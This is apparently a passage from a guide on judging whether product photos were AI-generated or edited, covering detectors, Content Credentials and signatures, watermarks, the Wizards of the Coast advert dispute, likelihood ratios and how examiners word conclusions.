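Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran 243 tests to examine how 13 companies were complying. All 13 meet California's size requirement, and they include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified all the images from its own generator.

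The group includes makers of audio and video tools, so the count isn't a success rate for product pictures. Still, it shows that a negative result from any one website rules out little. An investigator checking a bottle picture for watermarks has to try each provider's tool separately, and she would have found no tool for several large providers.

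## Editing records, and weighing the evidence

Since the pixels alone can't distinguish versions A, B and E, an investigator needs material from before the final export. The seller may still have it on her computer, and the company whose tool she used may have some of it.

### Originals, layered files and prompt logs

A camera original is the file as it left the camera. Many cameras can save a raw file, which holds the sensor's readings before the camera sharpens and compresses them. The investigator can subtract the original from the published picture, just as she would with any other source photo.

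Other pictures from the same shoot also help. People who photograph a bottle usually take several pictures, with small changes in angle, focus and reflections, and a forger would have to invent all of these consistently. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes guidance for forensic examiners. Version 2.0 of its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) recommends examining a series of images or a video, because even a trained examiner may miss manipulation in a single picture.

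A layered project file, such as a Photoshop document, keeps the parts of a manual composite separate. For version C it might contain the cut-out bottle, the counter and a painted shadow. The investigator can export the file, compress the result as the marketplace does, and check whether it matches the published picture. She should also switch off the bottle layer to see what is behind it. In a composite of two pictures the counter normally continues behind the bottle, whereas someone who cut up a finished picture would have had to fill a bottle-shaped hole. The layers still don't show where the counter came from, because a layer named "counter photo" can hold a generated image. She needs the counter's own original to find that out.

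A prompt log lists the instructions a user typed, any pictures uploaded and the time of each request. It is the most direct evidence for telling version A from version B, since only B starts from an uploaded photo of the bottle. A log from the provider's servers is better evidence than the seller's screenshot. If the model is open and the log includes the random seed and other settings, the investigator can also test the log by running the model again to see whether it produces nearly the same picture.

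Most of this material comes from the seller, who has an interest in the outcome and can choose what to hand over. But faking a consistent set of raw frames, layers and logs takes far more work than writing a false description.

### What Content Credentials record

Content Credentials record part of this history in the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, maintains the standard for them.

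C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how software should record AI work. Actions describe what happened to the picture, such as "created", "opened", "edited" or "placed". Ingredients are the files that went into it. An ingredient can be a parent file that someone opened and changed, a component placed in the picture, or an input to a model, such as a prompt or a reference photo. Regions mark where an action applied, using a rectangle, circle or polygon.

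A complete record could separate all five versions. The entries below apply C2PA's rules to the bottle pictures.

| Version | Actions | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| A: generated from text | Created by a model | The prompt, as an input |
| B: re-rendered from a photo | Created by a model | The prompt and the bottle photo, as inputs |
| C: photographed bottle, generated counter | Counter opened, bottle placed | A generated parent and a photographed component |
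| D: photographed bottle, photographed counter | Counter opened, bottle placed | A photographed parent and a photographed component |
| E: version D after a generative enhancer | Composite opened, then enhanced by a model | The finished composite, as a parent |

Many real records will contain less. C2PA presents the white paper as guidance, not binding requirements, and warns that prompts may contain personal data. A tool that leaves out the inputs produces the same record for A and B. Developers may also treat version B as an edit of the bottle photo, and the record then lists the photo as a parent.

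Regions are optional too, because some tools don't work on clearly defined areas, so a record without a region doesn't mean that the model changed the whole picture. A small region also doesn't mean that the other pixels are original. If the seller repairs the scratch and saves a fully regenerated image, her tool could mark 1% of the frame as edited even though a decoder generated all of it.

An investigator should also read the full list of actions and ingredients before relying on a source-type code. In one of C2PA's examples, a program enhances an existing picture with AI and applies the code for wholly generated media. In another, a program removes a tree with AI and applies the code for edited media.

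### What a valid signature proves

The signature protects the record in four steps:

1. The software computes a hash of the picture, h = H(x). A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. It puts h into a claim, together with hashes of the statements about actions and ingredients.
3. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. A checking program uses the matching public key to test the signature, computes H(x) again and compares it with h. It also checks whether the signer appears on a list of trusted signers.

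If everything matches, the protected parts of the picture and the record haven't changed since signing, and the key belongs to a recognised signer. C2PA states that its system doesn't assess whether the recorded information is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

Some parts of a record depend more on honesty than others. When an image generator signs its own output, its software normally writes the "created" action, so the investigator is mainly trusting the company. When the seller imports a counter image that has no record of its own, the signer may simply declare its source, as in C2PA's example of a generated background layer. A dishonest signer could declare the same layer to be a photograph, and the signature would still be valid.

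When the seller adds an ingredient photo that has its own credential, the software checks that credential and records the result. The new file usually doesn't include the ingredient's pixels, so the investigator can't repeat the full check from that file alone and should ask for the ingredient itself.

Gaps can also arise innocently. According to C2PA, if someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support credentials and then opens it in one that does, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop, although no entry describes it.

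The system also has technical weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking programs don't have to test whether a manufacturer has revoked a signing certificate. Adam Horshack had shown that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature while another tool rejected it, and neither displayed the revocation.

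The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed picture and changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without detection. The standard lets software exclude some data, such as location, from protection. An unchanged file can also fail validation. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for legal evidence. That is reasonable advice for a credential used on its own, but the examples don't make a valid record worthless. A seller who wants to mislead buyers rarely needs to forge a timestamp, because she can just not declare that the counter was generated. In most product disputes, it is more useful to ask who signed the record and whether that signer could have known what it contains.

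Viewers may not get enough information to judge how secure a record is. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that checking tools try to discourage people from relying too much on records signed at a low security level. It also notes that C2PA has no guidance yet on how to display security levels.

### What missing credentials mean

Most pictures reach an investigator without credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that credentials are voluntary and that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip them. Many cameras and editing programs never add them. On a marketplace, a picture without a record could be any of the five versions.

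A missing label is even weaker evidence, because a platform can read a record without showing it to users. When Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, only 169, about a third, got a correct AI label. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%.

A follow-up in March 2026 found some improvement, with LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelling all the content from OpenAI's models. But according to IPTC, Instagram seemed to read only ordinary IPTC metadata and LinkedIn only C2PA records, while Pinterest read both but missed Google's version of the C2PA record. The same picture can therefore have a label on one site and none on another. An investigator should inspect the file itself, ideally a copy from before the upload.

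Sometimes she can recover a lost record. A durable credential adds an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a compact description of the picture's content) that a service can use to find a stored copy of the record. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, discusses this approach. Recovery works only if the provider stored the record and the watermark or fingerprint still matches after editing. For a composite, the service might return the record for the counter as if it described the whole picture.

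If a recovered watermark and a signed record disagree, the investigator has a specific discrepancy to investigate. For instance, the record may list two photographs while the watermark points to an image model. The seller may have left an AI-generated counter out of the record, or a photo app may have used AI without her knowledge.

### The Wizards of the Coast advert

A company's admission settled one well-known dispute about partial AI use. On 4 January 2024, Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, advertised a new set on X with a picture of several cards in front of a Victorian-style laboratory. According to GeekWire's *Wizards of the Coast will adjust generative AI policy for Magic*, fans quickly noticed oddities in the background, including warped numbers on a pressure gauge.

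The company replied that the art "was created by humans and not AI", GameSpot's *Wizards Of The Coast Repeats Anti-AI Stance* reported the same week. On 7 January the company withdrew the denial. Commander's Herald's *Wizards Of The Coast Issues Apology For AI Art Ads* reproduces the posts, which said that AI components from standard tools like Photoshop had apparently got into the picture, although a person had made the overall image. PC Gamer's *Wizards of the Coast reverses course, admits to using AI* adds that the background came from an outside vendor.

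The advert resembles version C, with real products in front of a background that a model made at least in part. The warped gauge was a good clue, but it could have come from a wholly generated laboratory or from a small AI-filled patch in a hand-made one. The admission established that AI had contributed, which the gauge alone could not, but not which pixels came from a model. The company's longer statement, *An Update on Generative AI Tools and Magic*, says only that marketing images "may have included elements of generative AI". The vendor's layered file could have shown which parts were generated.

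Wizards of the Coast hadn't made the background, and it may have issued its denial because it believed its vendor. An advertiser's assurance is weak evidence if the advertiser hasn't seen the working files. The later admission deserves more weight because it embarrassed the company.

### The five pictures against each kind of evidence

The table assumes that each method works as intended and that every model and enhancer adds a readable watermark. Five pictures form ten possible pairs.

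| Evidence | A | B | C | D | E | Pairs that stay inseparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults, shadows, perspective | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | All ten |
| Bottle photo found and subtracted | No match | Same pose, redrawn details | Bottle matches | Bottle matches | Small differences everywhere | C–D, often B–E |
| Whole-image detector | High | High | Uncertain | Low | High | A–B, A–E, B–E, often C with any other |
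| Map of broken camera and JPEG traces | Empty | Empty | Bottle outlined | Bottle outlined | Empty | A–B, A–E, B–E, C–D |
| Generator traces, each part tested separately | Both parts | Both parts | Counter only | Neither part | Both parts | A–B, A–E, B–E |
| Watermark check of the whole file | Found | Found | Found or unclear | Not found | Found | A–B, A–E, B–E, often C with any other |
| Complete and honest record, or all working files | Prompt | Prompt and bottle photo | Photo and generated counter | Two photos | Composite and enhancer | None |
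| No record and no working files | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information | All ten |

A found source photo is the only comparison of finished pixels in the table that helps with A, B and E.

### How much a detector result should change an opinion

Most evidence falls between settling a question and leaving it untouched. Forensic scientists measure its strength with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two competing explanations:

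LR = P(finding | explanation 1) / P(finding | explanation 2)

A ratio of 10 means that the finding is ten times as probable under explanation 1. At a ratio of 1, it doesn't help to choose between them. To update an opinion, multiply the odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × LR

NIST's *Communicating forensic findings* presents European guidance that bases evaluation on this ratio. Under that guidance, the expert assesses the value of the findings and does not give an opinion on which explanation is true. The starting odds depend on the rest of the case, such as the seller's history or other testimony.

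*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports rates for the detector Corvi2023 that make a useful example. The last column below assumes the two explanations start out equally likely.

| Detector result | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of explanation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Standard inpainting | Untouched photo | 0.89 / 0.01 = 89 | 99% |
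| Flagged | Standard inpainting | Real photo after a round trip | 0.89 / 0.91 = 0.98 | 49% |
| Flagged | Edit with restored background | Untouched photo | 0.11 / 0.01 = 11 | 92% |
| Not flagged | Standard inpainting | Untouched photo | 0.11 / 0.99 = 0.11 | 10% |
| Not flagged | Edit with restored background | Untouched photo | 0.89 / 0.99 = 0.90 | 47% |

A flag is strong evidence against an untouched photo, but it barely helps distinguish invented content from a real photo that went through an autoencoder, because the detector flags both about equally often. The ratio of the two flagging rates is similar for other detectors in the same study, at about 1.04 for DDA, 0.97 for C2P-CLIP and 1.2 for SPAI.

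A negative result is weak in a different way, because it barely changes the probabilities. If the investigator thinks an untouched photo and a spliced edit are equally likely, a negative raises the probability of an untouched photo only from 50% to 53%. If she starts with a 10% suspicion that the seller spliced in a repair, a negative lowers that to about 9%.

The choice of alternative can matter more than the detector's accuracy. Suppose one in ten honest sellers had run their photo through an AI enhancer that leaves the same trace as a round trip. The detector would then flag 10% of honest photos (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91), and the ratio for standard inpainting would fall from 89 to 8.9. If half of honest sellers used such an enhancer, the ratio would be about 1.9. Nobody seems to have measured what share of honest marketplace sellers use one.

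Even the ratio of 89 is less precise than it looks. The 0.01 rate for untouched photos is rounded, and the detector's published precision implies a rate nearer 0.005, which would double the ratio. More importantly, all these rates are for one detector on one dataset. They may be quite different for images such as a glossy bottle on a white background.

Running more detectors doesn't solve the problem if they respond to the same trace. DDA's figures give a ratio of about 38 for a flag on standard inpainting against an untouched photo. Multiplying 89 by 38 suggests odds of about 3,400 to 1, but that assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. The correct calculation for two results is

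P(R₁ and R₂ | H) = P(R₁ | H) × P(R₂ | R₁, H)

where H is one of the explanations. Once Corvi2023 has picked up a decoder's trace, a flag from DDA is hardly surprising and adds little. An enhanced photo of a real bottle could easily set off both. To combine them properly, an investigator needs a test that records how often they err on the same pictures.

The same reasoning applies to missing credentials. If, for illustration, 95% of AI pictures and 99% of photographs on a marketplace have no readable credentials, their absence multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-generated rather than a photograph by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them.

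### What courts and evidence bodies make of such findings

Courts have started to deal with AI-generated evidence. Tan and colleagues mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video purporting to show a real witness and imposed sanctions for submitting it. Researchers have begun to test detectors on the sort of photographs people bring to court.

The largest effort described here is the CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus, which McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues prepared for a conference in November 2026 and describe in *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*. It contains 1,505 surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photos, of which 720 are authentic and 785 are manipulated or generated. In 349 pictures a model changed scene conditions such as weather or lighting, in 301 it added, removed or changed something important, and it generated the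 other 135 from text alone.

Among the consumer photos, a model removed damage from 28 and added damage to 19, so these photos are similar to the repaired scratch and the insurer's smashed crate. GPT Image 2, Gemini 3.1 with Nano Banana 2, and Firefly 5 produced most of the manipulated pictures, using prompts written to imitate an ordinary user.

The researchers ran four public detectors without further training. The best, D3, had an AUC of 0.674. It caught 47% of the manipulated pictures and wrongly flagged 22% of the authentic ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If a picture is as likely to be manipulated as authentic before the test, a flag raises the probability of manipulation to 68%, and a negative result lowers it to 41%. Neither result could be strong evidence in court, where McConvey and colleagues argue that casting doubt on genuine evidence is the more damaging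 mistake.

D3 did better on consumer photos (an AUC of 0.78) than on dashcam stills (0.55). In a small extra set of pictures that people refined by hand in Photoshop and ChatGPT, edits finished in Photoshop got very low manipulation scores, one of them 0.04. The test included no commercial detectors and no localisers, so it doesn't show the best that current tools can do.

SWGDE asks examiners to state competing propositions before they start, to look at both the visible content and the file's structure, and to have a comparably trained colleague review the result independently. Examiners should preserve the original file and limit their exposure to information they don't need, because knowing what a client suspects can bias them. They shouldn't report numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation. SWGDE covers admissibility in court separately, in *Legal and Scientific Support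 Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025).

This guidance is compatible with likelihood ratios but discourages careless use of them. An expert can calculate a likelihood ratio of 89 from the Corvi2023 study, but quoting it for a bottle photo would require evidence that the study's error rates apply to such photos. Until someone has tested suitable controls, it is more honest to give a verbal conclusion.

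The guidance doesn't fully fit product pictures. Its sample propositions, "the image is authentic" and "the image is not authentic", are too broad for the seller's five versions, because an honest version C and a dishonest version D would both count as inauthentic. A more useful pair is "the seller photographed this bottle" and "a model redrew this bottle from a photo". The guidance's advice on computer-generated images also concentrates on human features such as skin and hair, which a bottle doesn't have.

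### Wording a conclusion

A good conclusion states the finding, the explanations it favours and the ones it leaves open. These model wordings can be adapted to the seller's picture:

- **The working files match.** "The bottle's pixels match the seller's camera original. Her layered file reproduces the published picture, and the tool's log contains the same generated counter. These findings strongly support a composite of a photographed bottle and an AI-generated counter."
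- **A valid credential is the only record.** "The file carries a valid signature from the named company. The signed record lists an AI-generated counter and a photographed bottle. We have not confirmed the sources of these parts independently."
- **A detector flags the picture.** "The result supports processing by an image model over an untouched photograph. It does not show whether the model invented the bottle, redrew it from a photo or enhanced an existing picture."
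- **A detector doesn't flag the picture.** "The detector found no trace above its threshold. It often misses small AI edits in otherwise original photographs, so this result does not establish that the picture is free of AI content."
- **A map outlines the bottle.** "The bottle and the counter appear to have different processing histories. This supports a composite or a local edit, but does not show which part, if either, came from an image model."
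- **Someone admits using AI.** "The advertiser has confirmed that AI tools contributed to the background. The available evidence does not establish which parts of the background they produced."
- **Undetermined.** "We cannot determine whether a model generated this picture from text or redrew it from a photograph of a real bottle. The findings are about equally probable under both explanations. The seller's reference photo or the provider's prompt log could distinguish them."

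"Undetermined" should always refer to a particular question, because an investigator may be confident that a model produced the pixels and still not know whether the bottle exists. The word also shouldn't imply suspicion. If the seller has lost her original files, the question stays open, and the loss alone doesn't count against her.
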